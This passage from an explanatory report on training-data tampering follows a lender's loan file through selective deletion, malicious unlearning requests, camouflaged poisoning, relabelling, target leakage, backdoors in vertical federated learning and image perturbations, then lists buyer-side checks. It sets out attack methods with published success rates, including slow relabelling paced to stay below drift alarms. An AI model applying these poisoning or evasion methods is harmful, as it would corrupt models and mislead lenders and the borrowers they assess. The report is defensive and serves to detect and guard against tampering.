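m(μ − v)/(n − m).

Here that is −40 × 0.95/960, or about −4 percentage points. A lender that trusted the new rate would expect about 10 defaults from its next 1,000 loans in the district but actually have about 50.

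The 40 records are 0.004% of the table. If the overall default rate is also 5%, deleting them lowers it by less than 0.004 percentage points, well within its chance variation of 0.02 points. The district's own rate falls by nearly six times its chance variation, so a lender that looks at the district separately should notice the drop.

Inspecting the remaining records one by one finds nothing wrong, because all 960 borrowers exist and their incomes, debts and repayment histories are correct. Filters for false records don't help either, since they can only discard more records.

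A gap like this can also have an innocent cause. For example, a bank may move defaulted loans to a debt collector's system, and the export to the broker may then leave them out. Missing defaulters are a reason for the lender to ask questions, but they don't prove there was a break-in.

### How deletion compares with insertion

Statisticians call this kind of tampering subtractive contamination. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines it as the removal of up to ηn records from a sample of n, where η is the adversary's budget. The matching limit for insertion is nη/(1 − η) records, which makes the inserted records a share η of the final file. With η = 4%, an intruder could delete 40 of the district's records or insert 41.

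Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, describe deletion as "selective censoring". Each record x survives with a probability a(x) that the adversary chooses, and on average at least a share 1/(1 + ε) must survive. If p(x) is the original share of records of kind x and p′(x) the share afterwards, then

p′(x) ≤ (1 + ε)·p(x).

In the district, all the records of borrowers who repaid survive, as do one in five records of defaulters. The surviving share of records is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, so ε is about 0.042. Borrowers who repaid rise from 95% of the records to about 99%, the maximum under the formula.

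Insertion has the opposite limit, p′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)·p(x), where ε is the inserted share. A few deletions can therefore wipe out a rare kind of record but cannot make any kind much more common. A few insertions can make a rare kind common but hardly dilute the rest. The difference is large for the lender:

| Change in the district's default rate | By deletion | By insertion |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | 40 defaulters | 3,800 invented borrowers who repaid |
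| From 5% to 9.5% | 475 borrowers who repaid | 50 invented defaulters |

Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that deletion and insertion are about equally powerful when a tester must decide which of two known distributions a tampered dataset came from. The tester needs about the same number of records in both cases, up to constant factors and a slight increase in ε.

The theorem and the table are consistent because they concern adversaries with different goals. Suppose the tester must tell a district with a 5% default rate from one with a 1% rate. Deleting about 4% of the records makes the risky district look safe, and inserting about 4% makes the safe district look risky, so either change defeats the tester. But an intruder at the broker wants to move one particular district's rate in one direction, and one method may require changing far fewer records than the other.

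Vallinayagam and colleagues also found that an adversary who has seen the sample is hardly stronger than one who has not. In Deng and colleagues' setting, an adversary who deleted records without seeing the data achieved almost nothing, but the adversary in the newer work knows both distributions and can delete by rule. An intruder with a login to the broker's database could similarly delete four in five of the district's defaulters without studying the records.

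### How few removals can change a prediction

A default rate is simple enough that anyone can see which records to remove, but it is much harder to tell which training records support a given answer from a neural network. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Datamodels* for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the images. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. A negative margin means a wrong answer. They then fitted the formula

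margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the half that the network saw and 0 if it was not. The weight θᵢ estimates how much image i helps the network classify that one test image.

To find a small set of images that a prediction depends on, they removed the 10 with the largest weights, then the 20 largest, the 40 largest and so on, and retrained each time. From these results they estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe. They did this for 300 randomly chosen test images:

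| Share of test images | Removals that made the networks wrong on average | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fewer than 40 | 0.08% |
| Over 25% | Fewer than 100 | 0.2% |
| About half | 250 or fewer | 0.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure, under 200, for half the images. For more than 90% of the 300 images, retraining confirmed that the estimated set was large enough.

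*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) reports similar results for simple text classifiers. Removing tens of training examples would have flipped many predictions, including some made with high confidence, and in one case removing a single example would have been enough.

These numbers apply to an attacker with excellent information, since Ilyas and colleagues had the whole training set and knew exactly how the networks learned. Computing was less of an obstacle, because one machine with eight processors could train the 300,000 networks in about a week. When the team ranked the images with the best of the older methods, changing the answers for 20% of the test images took over 600 removals per test image rather than 40. Random deletion does far less, as networks trained on half the images still reached about 90% accuracy. Each set of removals also targeted a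 single test image, so an attacker who wanted to change the answers for a whole group might need many more.

### How few removals can reverse a published finding

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked whether an economics study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations, because real surveys always lose some. Checking every possible set of dropped observations is impractical. With 400 observations, there are over a billion ways to drop four, and checking them all at one second each would take more than 33 years.

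Their shortcut gives each observation n a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the observation stays and 0 if it goes. If φ is the result of interest, then

φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σ (wₙ − 1)ψₙ,

where φ(1) is the result with all the data, and ψₙ is the rate at which the result changes with the weight of observation n. The method has three steps:

1. Compute ψₙ for every observation from the original analysis.
2. Sort the observations and drop those that push the result furthest in the unwanted direction.
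3. Run the analysis once more without them to check that the result really changes.

Each defaulter has a ψₙ of 0.95/1,000 for the district's default rate. The shortcut predicts that dropping 40 of them lowers the rate by 3.8 percentage points, close to the exact answer of 4.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known studies, with very different results:

| Finding | Observations dropped to reverse its direction | Share of the sample |
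|---|---|---|
| Effect of small loans on household profit in Mexico | 1 of about 16,500 | 0.006% |
| Medicaid in Oregon gives people more days of normal activity | 73 | 0.33% |
| Medicaid in Oregon improves self-rated health | 275 | 1.18% |
| Cash transfers in Mexico raise poor households' consumption (last period) | 697 | 6.63% |

Dropping 10 people made the finding on days of normal activity statistically insignificant. The fragile findings had small effects relative to the noise in the data, and they were fragile even in large samples. Buying more records from the same supplier helps if an intruder can delete a fixed number of them, but not if the intruder can delete a fixed share.

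Results can depend on a few records even after outliers are removed. In the cash-transfer study, the original analysis had cut off very high consumption values for households that were not poor, but dropping three more households made the effect on that group insignificant in each of the last two periods.

Here too the search used every observation and the exact analysis, and its purpose was to study accidental loss rather than attacks. It shows that a small set of records can decide the result, but an outsider with only a rough idea of the data might not find that set. The search also concerned the sign of one average effect, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many deletions would change a lending model. The lender's problem is more worrying in one respect, because an attacker could use the label and the district to identify the records to remove.

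### Malicious deletion requests

An attacker may be able to get records deleted by requesting it, without breaking in. Privacy laws let people demand the removal of their data. Some developers want to honour such requests in trained models through unlearning, which changes a model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been used. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) also discusses unlearning as a way to remove the effects of data poisoning.

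The surest way to remove the influence of deleted records from a model is to retrain it without them. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed approximations. A common one, gradient ascent, trains the existing model a little further to increase its error on the deleted records.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested what happens when someone requests the removal of records that a model was never trained on. The attacker submitted between 10 and 100 images, typically training images with small, calculated changes. With full access to the model, the attacker reduced accuracy on new images to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet, a larger collection. An attacker who could only query the model's errors reduced accuracy to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. The attacker could also sharply reduce accuracy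 on one class while accuracy on the others fell by less than 10 percentage points.

The requests were difficult to check because an honest user may send a recompressed copy of a photograph, so a check must accept small differences. The researchers tried six checks that compared submitted images with stored fingerprints or originals. When the attacker kept the changes small, the malicious images scored closer to the originals than honest recompressed copies did on most checks.

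A better procedure is to find the stored record closest to the one submitted for deletion and forget the stored record, so that altered images never reach the model. Even then, the model's accuracy depended on which genuine records were forgotten. When Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of ten real training images, forgetting the worst set raised the model's error on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for an ordinary set.

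The lender can avoid most of this danger. It can use account numbers to delete exactly the stored record, and retraining a model on a loan table usually takes little computing power. The experiments covered only image classifiers and gradient-ascent methods, and Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few companies had deployed unlearning.

*Hidden Poison*, a 2022 paper by Di and colleagues, introduced another attack. The attacker first inserts two sets of records into the training data: poison, and camouflage that cancels its effect. The trained model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage. Deleting it lets the poison take effect. In experiments on image classifiers, this worked even when the developer retrained from scratch, because the poison was still in the data.

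A crude version of this attack is possible on the loan file. Suppose an intruder adds 50 invented defaulters and 950 invented borrowers who repaid. The district now has 100 defaults in 2,000 records, so its default rate is still 5%. If deletion requests later remove the 950, 100 defaults remain in 1,050 records, and the rate rises to 9.5%. Comparing default rates would not reveal the initial additions, but counting records would show that the district's total had doubled. The researchers' camouflage is less conspicuous because they designed it to cancel the effect of particular poisoned records.

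Later papers extended the idea to backdoors. The attacker in *ReVeil* (2025) needs no access to the developer's model to prepare the records, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) uses correctly labeled poison and camouflage. A developer that tests a model only before release would miss all of these attacks, so it should repeat its tests after every batch of deletions.

### California's deletion platform

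California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets a resident send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. The platform opened in January 2026, and brokers have had to process requests since 1 August. The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, reports over 650 registered brokers.

A request passes through four stages:

1. A separate state system confirms that the person lives in California.
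2. The person enters and verifies details such as an email address and phone number, which DROP stores only in scrambled form.
3. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. The broker reports a status for the request, such as "deleted", "exempt" or "record not found", within 90 days.

CalPrivacy reported that 70% of users had their information deleted by at least 100 brokers by early October. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported over 600,000 users in late November, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. That makes at least 120 million deletions. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, notes that the brokers reported the underlying figures themselves.

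These deletions are lawful, and a buyer has no reason to resist them, but they may leave uneven gaps in the data. Only Californians can use DROP, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways the published totals do not show. If a tenth of the district's borrowers who repaid asked for deletion and no defaulter did, the default rate would rise from 5% to 5.5%. Even such an extreme difference between the groups would have a small effect compared with that of the 40 chosen deletions.

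The gaps left by deletion also differ between brokers. Records collected directly from the consumer or from public sources can be exempt, and California's law excludes businesses to the extent that federal credit-reporting or financial-privacy law covers them. A lender's repayment histories may therefore remain while the marketing data it buys to supplement them disappears. Some brokers also register late. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400 over late registration and to honour DROP requests.

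The state's registry can help a buyer see which brokers fall under the law. Brokers must disclose there whether they shared data with generative AI developers in the past year. But CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some brokers have given incorrect information, which can cost them $200 a day.

Forging a deletion request would be an attack, but no public report describes anyone using forged DROP requests to bias a dataset, and the residency check would make it laborious to impersonate 40 particular borrowers. Some other identity checks are weaker. In 2019 the Oxford researcher James Pavur, with his fiancée's consent, requested copies of her data in her name from about 150 companies. About a quarter of those that held data on her sent it without a serious identity check. Pavur did not request deletions, but a company that accepts weak proof of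 identity for a copy may also accept it for a deletion.

An intruder already inside a broker's systems could delete the 40 defaulters without forging any requests and record "consumer request" as the reason in the change log. The lender can ask the broker to reconcile the deletions in its log with the requests it received and, for DROP requests, with the statuses it reported to the state.

### Wiped databases and a withdrawn dataset

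Wholesale deletion is much easier to notice. In July 2020 an automated attack began wiping databases left open to the internet without a password. It overwrote their contents with random characters and the word "meow", and within days it had hit nearly 4,000 databases, most of them running the Elasticsearch or MongoDB software. The attacker left no ransom demand or explanation.

The "Meow" attack shows that an attacker may destroy data even with nothing to gain, so a supplier cannot assume that records are safe because they are worthless to thieves. Only owners with a separate backup could restore their data. A backup that could be erased with the same login as the original data would not have helped against a more thorough attacker. Nobody has shown that the attack disrupted the training of a model.

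A dataset can also disappear without an attack, when its publisher withdraws it. LAION-5B was a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the list, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. LAION, the nonprofit that published the list, took it down.

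LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and other partners. In the eight months between the withdrawal and this release, developers could not get the dataset from LAION, and existing copies still contained links to illegal images. The new version has about 5.5 billion entries, so it differs from the original by far more than the 2,236 links. Anyone who switched versions needed to compare them before treating results from the two as equivalent.

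The usual advice to keep an unchanged copy of every delivery has limits. A buyer must not keep illegal material as a backup, and a person's right to deletion may extend to archived copies. The buyer can still keep a dated note of what it removed and why, with record counts from before and after the removal.

### Finding out what is missing

To detect selective deletion, the lender needs to know what the file should contain. It has several ways to find out:

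| Check | What it shows in the loan example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by district and outcome, signed by the branches before the broker receives the data | 10 defaulters where the branches counted 50 | Deletions before the count, groups that nobody counted, and genuine defaulters replaced by the same number of invented ones |
| An earlier copy of the same file | The 40 missing account numbers | Records deleted before the first copy, and new loans that never arrived |
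| A second source, such as a credit bureau | A default rate near 5% instead of 1% | Deletions at an origin that both sources share, and differences smaller than the usual disagreement between them |

The counts must cover outcomes as well as districts. If an intruder deletes the records of 40 defaulters and inserts 40 for borrowers who repaid, the district still has 1,000 records. Comparing the data with a second source also requires care, because brokers buy from one another and may define "default" differently.

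The lender can also pick a sample of loans from the branches' own books and look for them in the delivered file. Checking the file's loans against the books would not reveal the deletions, because every loan still in the file is correct. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 missing records, the lender would need to check about 72,000 loans drawn from all the branches or about 72 drawn from the district. If it draws only from the district's 50 defaulters, two loans are enough for a 96% chance.

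## Altered values and added features

Altering existing records does not change how many there are. If someone at the broker relabels 40 of the district's 50 defaulters as "repaid", 10 defaulters remain among 1,000 borrowers, and the default rate falls from 5% to 1%. Deleting the same 40 records would lower the rate almost as much, but a count would show that they were missing.

In general, changing m values from v to v′ in a file of n records moves the mean by

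m(v′ − v)/n.

Here that is 40 × (0 − 1)/1,000, or −4 percentage points. Relabelling is cheap in both directions, unlike deletion and insertion:

| Change in the district's default rate | By relabelling | By deletion | By insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | 40 defaulters | 40 defaulters | 3,800 invented borrowers who repaid |
| From 5% to 9.5% | 45 borrowers who repaid | 475 borrowers who repaid | 50 invented defaulters |

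The intruder can also keep the table's overall default rate unchanged by swapping the outcomes of the 40 district borrowers with those of 40 borrowers elsewhere who repaid. The 40 extra defaults are too few to notice among the other 999,000 records.

Relabelling, unlike deletion, leaves false records in the file, so the lender can detect it by checking the file's loans against the branches' books. Of the 990 district borrowers now marked as repaid, 40 did not repay, and a random sample of about 70 of the 990 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 40.

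### Values, units and the meaning of categories

An intruder can alter feature values in more ways than labels. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues distinguish attacks that change features from attacks that change the relationship between a feature and the outcome. In their example of the second kind, the attacker alters how cell texture correlates with malignancy in a table of breast-cancer measurements.

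An intruder could alter the loan file by swapping the incomes of defaulters with those of borrowers who repaid. The income column would keep the same average, extremes and histogram because it would contain the same numbers. A model trained on the file would learn the wrong relationship between income and default. To detect the swap, the lender would have to look at income and outcome together, for example by comparing the average income of defaulters with last year's figure.

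Changing a feature's units can corrupt a model even when every number is accurate. Suppose a linear model lowers an applicant's predicted risk by 1 percentage point for every $10,000 of yearly income. If the training file gives monthly incomes instead, the fitted model will subtract 1 point for every $833. An applicant who then enters a yearly income of $48,000 gets 58 points off instead of 4.8 and looks safe whatever else the application contains. More generally, if a feature is multiplied by k in the training data but not in later use, its effect in a simple linear model is 1/k times what it should be. If applicants also enter monthly incomes, the factor cancels out and the predictions are unaffected. Harm arises only when units don't match, either between training and use or between parts of one file.

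Categories can change meaning in a similar way. If code 2 means "paid late" and code 3 means "written off", an intruder can reverse them by swapping their definitions in the data dictionary, the document that explains the codes. The data file's hash still matches because the file hasn't changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of the May 2025 guidance warns that malicious changes to metadata, the information that describes a dataset, also put the system at risk. A buyer should therefore check the dictionary's hash as well as the data's.

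Most changes of meaning have innocent causes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives two examples from hospital data: the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes, which may have introduced breaks in the records, and the addition of a code for COVID-19 in 2020. A model trained on records from before and after either change may treat the difference in coding as a real difference in the patients.

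### Undisclosed changes to US health datasets

In July 2025 *The Lancet* published a study of changes that a data supplier, the US federal government, made without telling its users. Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, conducted the study. They examined 232 health datasets that agencies had edited in the first two months of President Trump's second term, leaving out those that agencies update regularly (Galvin, 2025, *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown*).

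The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* describes the study's method. The researchers took published dataset descriptions from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the latter's disease-control agency, the CDC, for the period from 20 January to 25 March. They used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to look for words that had changed between the Internet Archive's copy of each description and the current version.

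About half of the datasets had substantial changes. The agencies had altered a classification, such as a column heading, in 89 datasets and descriptive text in about 25. The most common edit, in 106 datasets, replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets carried a note of the change. One Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on 2021 health care use stayed the same from its publication in 2022 until March 2025, when its "gender" column became "sex".

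The timing matches an executive order of 20 January that required federal agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". Its stated aim was to restore "biological truth". Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that the agencies were complying with the order, but the agencies had not confirmed or explained the edits. People disagree about the policy, but the unrecorded changes to headings are a separate problem for data users. Survey respondents may answer a question about gender differently from one about sex, so a new heading can misdescribe answers to the old question. A new heading can also correct an error. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the edit made the description more consistent, because the agency had used both words for the same data.

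The publishers had authority over these datasets, so the study does not describe a compromise. It did not check numbers, and it could include only datasets with an archived copy, and these may not be typical. But it shows that a reputable supplier can change a column's stated contents and leave the change log empty. The researchers found the edits because someone else had kept the earlier versions.

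### Records joined to the wrong people

A lender that buys scores matches them to its loans by a key, usually an identity number. If the keys are wrong, the lender attaches genuine scores to the wrong people's loans. This can happen by accident when someone sorts one column of a spreadsheet without the others, and an intruder can cause it by editing only the key column.

Random mismatches weaken a feature. If a share s of the records receive another borrower's score at random, the score's correlation with default shrinks to 1 − s times its true value. If 30% of the records are mismatched, a simple linear model gives the score 70% of the weight it would have with correct matches. The model becomes less accurate for all borrowers, but its predictions aren't pushed in any particular direction.

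An intruder who chooses the mismatches can do more damage by giving the district's 50 defaulters the scores of reliable borrowers from elsewhere. A flexible model would then learn that good scores mean little in that district. Summaries of the score column would again not reveal the change. The lender can test the join by requesting a second fact with each score, such as year of birth, and counting how often it agrees with the lender's own record. An intruder who edits only the keys will cause a sudden rise in disagreements.

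### A column that gives away the answer

Suppose the broker's next delivery adds a "risk flag" column. The flag is 1 for every past borrower who defaulted and 0 for every past borrower who repaid, but it is also 0 for every new applicant.

A model trained on this file only has to predict default when the flag is 1. The lender sets aside 100,000 records for testing. If 5% of them are defaults, the model catches all 5,000 and raises no false alarms. Once the model is in use, about 50 of the next 1,000 borrowers in the district default, and it predicts none of those defaults. Its accuracy is still 95% because it is right about the 950 who repay, so a lender that tracks only accuracy might see a modest decline and not realize that the model is missing every default. The decline appears only after the loans have had time to go bad.

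Researchers call this target leakage, meaning that a feature contains information about the answer that will not exist when the model makes its prediction. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) explains that the model still does well in testing because the revealing feature is present in all the data used for cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of a dataset and tests on the rest.

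A test set from the same supplier also fails to reveal the leak, because the label leaks into the feature inside each record, including every test record. This happens even if the lender splits the file perfectly, with no borrower in both halves. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for finding leakage, demonstrates this with a feature computed from the outcome. The split between training and test data is the same with and without the feature, so the inflated score can only come from the feature.

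A perfect test score would make most analysts suspicious, but an intruder can make the flag a less accurate predictor. Suppose the flag is 1 for 60% of past defaulters and 1% of borrowers who repaid. In the full table of 1,000,000 records with 50,000 defaults, the flag is then 0 for 20,000 defaulters and 940,500 borrowers who repaid. A model that uses only the flag gives all of these people a default risk of 2.1%. Its test results will look good but plausible, yet it will also give every new applicant a risk of 2.1%, less than half the true rate of 5%.

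Leakage also happens without an intruder. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a hospital patient will die before discharge. Many such models use diagnosis codes that staff finalise only after the patient has left or died. Using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, they trained three models on only these codes. They tested the models on later admissions, excluding patients who also appeared in the training data.

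The best model reached an AUROC of 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The codes with the most weight included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care", which are of little use to a doctor who wants advance warning. Less obvious codes also leaked information about the outcome. One model relied heavily on "superficial injury to the cornea", possibly because staff record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

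Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that used this hospital's data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used the codes, although the data's documentation warns against it. The review covers one well-documented source, so it cannot show how common the error is in commercial data. A lender could easily make the same mistake with a credit score. If it buys today's scores for loans made three years ago, the scores already reflect which of those borrowers defaulted.

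Averages can also leak the outcome. Suppose the "neighbourhood stability score" is the default rate on a borrower's street, and the broker counts the borrower's own loan in it. The borrower's outcome then makes up 2% of the score on a street with 50 loans, and all of it on a street with one. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which compares five kinds of leakage on eight datasets, found this pattern with a category that carried no real information. The leaked average inflated the test score more when there were fewer records per category.

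*REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, asks researchers to justify each feature that might stand in for the outcome. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis from antibiotics that doctors usually prescribe after diagnosing it. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction first, then checking whether each variable's value was known by then. They prefer the time the computer stored the value, because other dates in a record can be misleading. The lender can ask the broker for the same information, and has good reason to leave out a column if the broker cannot say when it computed the values.

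### Suppliers that take part in training and use

The risk flag causes harm when it stops appearing. A malicious supplier can be more precise in vertical federated learning, where each party holds different features. Each party converts its features into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the party with the labels combines the embeddings to make a prediction. The suppliers send embeddings again whenever someone uses the model, so a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor during training and later insert the trigger for any applicant it chooses.

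*Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that predicts loan risk with help from an online shop, though its experiments mostly used images. In one experiment, two parties each held half of every image in CIFAR-10. The malicious party had no labels but knew one image from the class it wanted the model to predict. It used the feedback it received during training to guess which other images belonged to that class, then tampered with 1% of the training images, changing only its own half of each. Afterwards, a small white square used as the trigger made the model give the chosen answer 94.98% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 80.96% to 80.69%. A similar attack in *BadVFL* (2023) succeeded 85% of the time and lowered accuracy by 4%.

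Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested nine such attacks under common conditions, adding five datasets in which different parties' features differ naturally. The attack by Xuan and colleagues gave these results:

| Dataset | Kind of data | Classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
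| CIFAR-10 | Images cut in half | 10 | 76.5% | 76.1% | 57.2% |
| Satellite | Images | 4 | 66.8% | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| KUHAR | Table | 18 | 62.9% | 39.0% | 6.8% |
| PTB-XL | Mixed | 5 | 43.9% | 40.9% | 73.6% |
| Vehicle | Table | 3 | 83.5% | 83.7% | 93.3% |
| NUSWIDE | Table | 2 | 78.4% | 78.0% | 99.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these attacks are much less effective than earlier papers implied. Taken over all the datasets, that is right. But the lender has a table and two classes, and on the two tables with the fewest classes, six of the nine attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. (With two classes, an attack that did nothing would probably score about 50%.)

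They also argue that no existing attack is practical, because each needs information about the labels or the task that the other party has no duty to share. This objection is weaker for the lender, because a broker that sells it repayment data can guess what it wants to predict and may already know who defaulted.

Detection is more reassuring for the lender. A simple measure of how unusual each embedding looked separated tampered records from clean ones with an AUROC close to 1 when an attack worked well, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 when it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Attackers who knew about this measure might evade it more often. Repairing the model's answers was much harder than detecting the tampering. On KUHAR, the defence that reduced attack success the most, from 20.5% to 6.2% on average, also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 62.8% to 0.3%.

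### Small changes to every image

An intruder with full write access can alter every record slightly instead of a few records a lot. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) showed how much this could damage image classifiers of the time. They had a protective use in mind, in which a social media company could alter its users' photographs before publication so that nobody could usefully train on copies.

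Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and the researchers changed each by at most 8. They chose changes that would make a model trained on clean data misclassify each picture, but kept the correct labels. A picture of a dog altered to be classified as a cat still looks like a dog to a person. A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate faint cat features with the label "dog", and later classifies real cats as dogs.

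Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a version of the attack cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. Random changes of the same size only lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 90.52%. The networks also scored 99.99% on the altered pictures they had trained on, so a test set with the same alterations would probably have hidden the problem.

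The attack depended on altering nearly all the training data. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were clean, accuracy recovered to 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. The altered pictures added little, but the buyer would still have a usable model. A buyer with a second, clean supplier would lose far less than one whose data was all altered.

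Fowl and colleagues tried seven defences. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small changes by creating new ones throughout training, restored accuracy to 83.01%. None of the others got above 25%. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and also lowers accuracy on clean data. In one ImageNet example, accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91%.

Later results are mixed. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) tested four kinds of perturbation and found that ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised accuracy by an average of 38%. But *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that no single compression technique works against every kind of perturbation. Attackers have also adapted to adversarial training. It reached only 74.5% accuracy on the altered data in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes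 Error Optimisation* (2025), 21.5% below training on the original data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that earlier perturbations designed to survive adversarial training fail when the defender trains against large enough changes, but that its new method holds up better.

Most developers today start from a model already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this weakens many perturbations, though they did not test the 2021 method. A standard network pretrained on ImageNet reached 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. On data altered by six earlier methods, it reached between 23.17% and 82.72%, exceeding 60% for four of them. Li and colleagues then designed a perturbation for pretrained models that lowered accuracy to 14.40%.

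Neither attackers nor defenders have a lasting advantage, so a buyer of images should not rely on its training method to undo such changes. The lender is at less risk because, while an image has thousands of values that can each shift without anyone noticing, a loan record has perhaps forty, and many of them, such as the number of missed payments, cannot be changed by a small amount.

### Telling drift from an attack

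Data also changes because the world does, which engineers call drift. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of the May 2025 guidance, gradual change makes drift more likely, while abrupt and dramatic change makes an attempt to compromise the model more likely, because attackers often want quick, significant results.

The paper's first example of drift does not fit the rule. When a data pipeline switches from miles to kilometres, every recorded distance rises by 61% overnight. The change is abrupt and dramatic but not malicious, like the arrival of a new diagnosis code. Suppliers change formats all the time, so most sudden jumps buyers see will probably have an ordinary explanation.

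The other half of the rule is more dangerous because it lets a patient intruder avoid suspicion. Suppose the broker sends an updated file every month, and the intruder relabels four of the district's defaulters before each delivery. The default rate falls by 0.4 percentage points a month, less than the 0.7 points that chance might produce. After ten months it has fallen from 5% to 1%. A lender would not investigate any of these changes if it compared each delivery only with the previous one and looked into only moves above 0.7 points.

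No public case shows an intruder poisoning a training set this slowly. The closest support comes from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who argue that attackers who can reach many records will often prefer many small changes to a few large ones, because a buyer who detects the poison may throw away the whole training set. Their argument is about the size of changes, but the same motive applies to speed. The intruders at the data brokers in 2013 had access for months, which is long enough to make changes this gradually.

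The speed of a change helps the lender decide how quickly to respond, since a sudden jump can ruin the next model. To find the cause, the lender has to ask who made the change, when and why, which the supplier's signed change log should record. A missing explanation does not prove an attack, as the federal health datasets show.

### Checks for altered and added data

Five checks cover most of the changes described above:

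1. Fix a schema, a written list of the columns, their units, the permitted codes and what each code means. Reject any delivery that departs from it until someone has explained the difference. This would stop the risk flag on arrival, because the lender never ordered it.
2. Test units and ranges for each column as a whole as well as value by value. A yearly income of $4,000 is possible for one borrower, but a median that drops from $48,000 to $4,000 almost certainly means monthly figures.
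3. Compare the file with the last version record by record, and with a much older version too. The outcome of a loan that closed two years ago should rarely change. In the slow attack, this check would turn up four changed outcomes in the first month, and a comparison of default rates with the original file would show a fall of 0.8 points after two.
4. Retrain the model without each new column. If the test score collapses, find out when the supplier computes the column's values.
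5. Test the model on records from another source.

The fourth check can raise false alarms and miss real tampering. Removing a good new feature also lowers the score, so a large drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. If an intruder adds two columns that both reveal the outcome, removing either one changes the score little, so the lender should also try removing all the new columns together.

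The lender can test for a leaking column more quickly, without retraining, by comparing the column's values in past records with its values for current applicants. The risk flag is 1 in about 5% of past records, so the lender would expect about 50 flags among 1,000 new applicants but would find none. The test works before any new loan has gone bad, but it would miss a column that the intruder fills with random flags for new applicants.

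The fifth check covers that case if the lender builds the test set from the outcomes in the branches' own books and the features as they stood on the day of each application. If the broker fills in the risk flag for these old loans today, the flag will copy the outcome again, and the model will pass. The test set also needs enough defaults. A set of 200 loans with a 5% default rate contains about 10, and a model that relies on the flag will miss all of them.

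## Checking a delivery before it is accepted

The lender should put each new file from the broker through five steps before any training job can read it:

| Step | What the lender does | What it knows if the file passes | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | Receives the file on an isolated system and scans it | Opening the file is unlikely to harm other systems | Whether the records are true |
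| 2. Hash and signature | Computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint, and checks the broker's signature | This is exactly the file the broker approved | Whether someone changed the records earlier |
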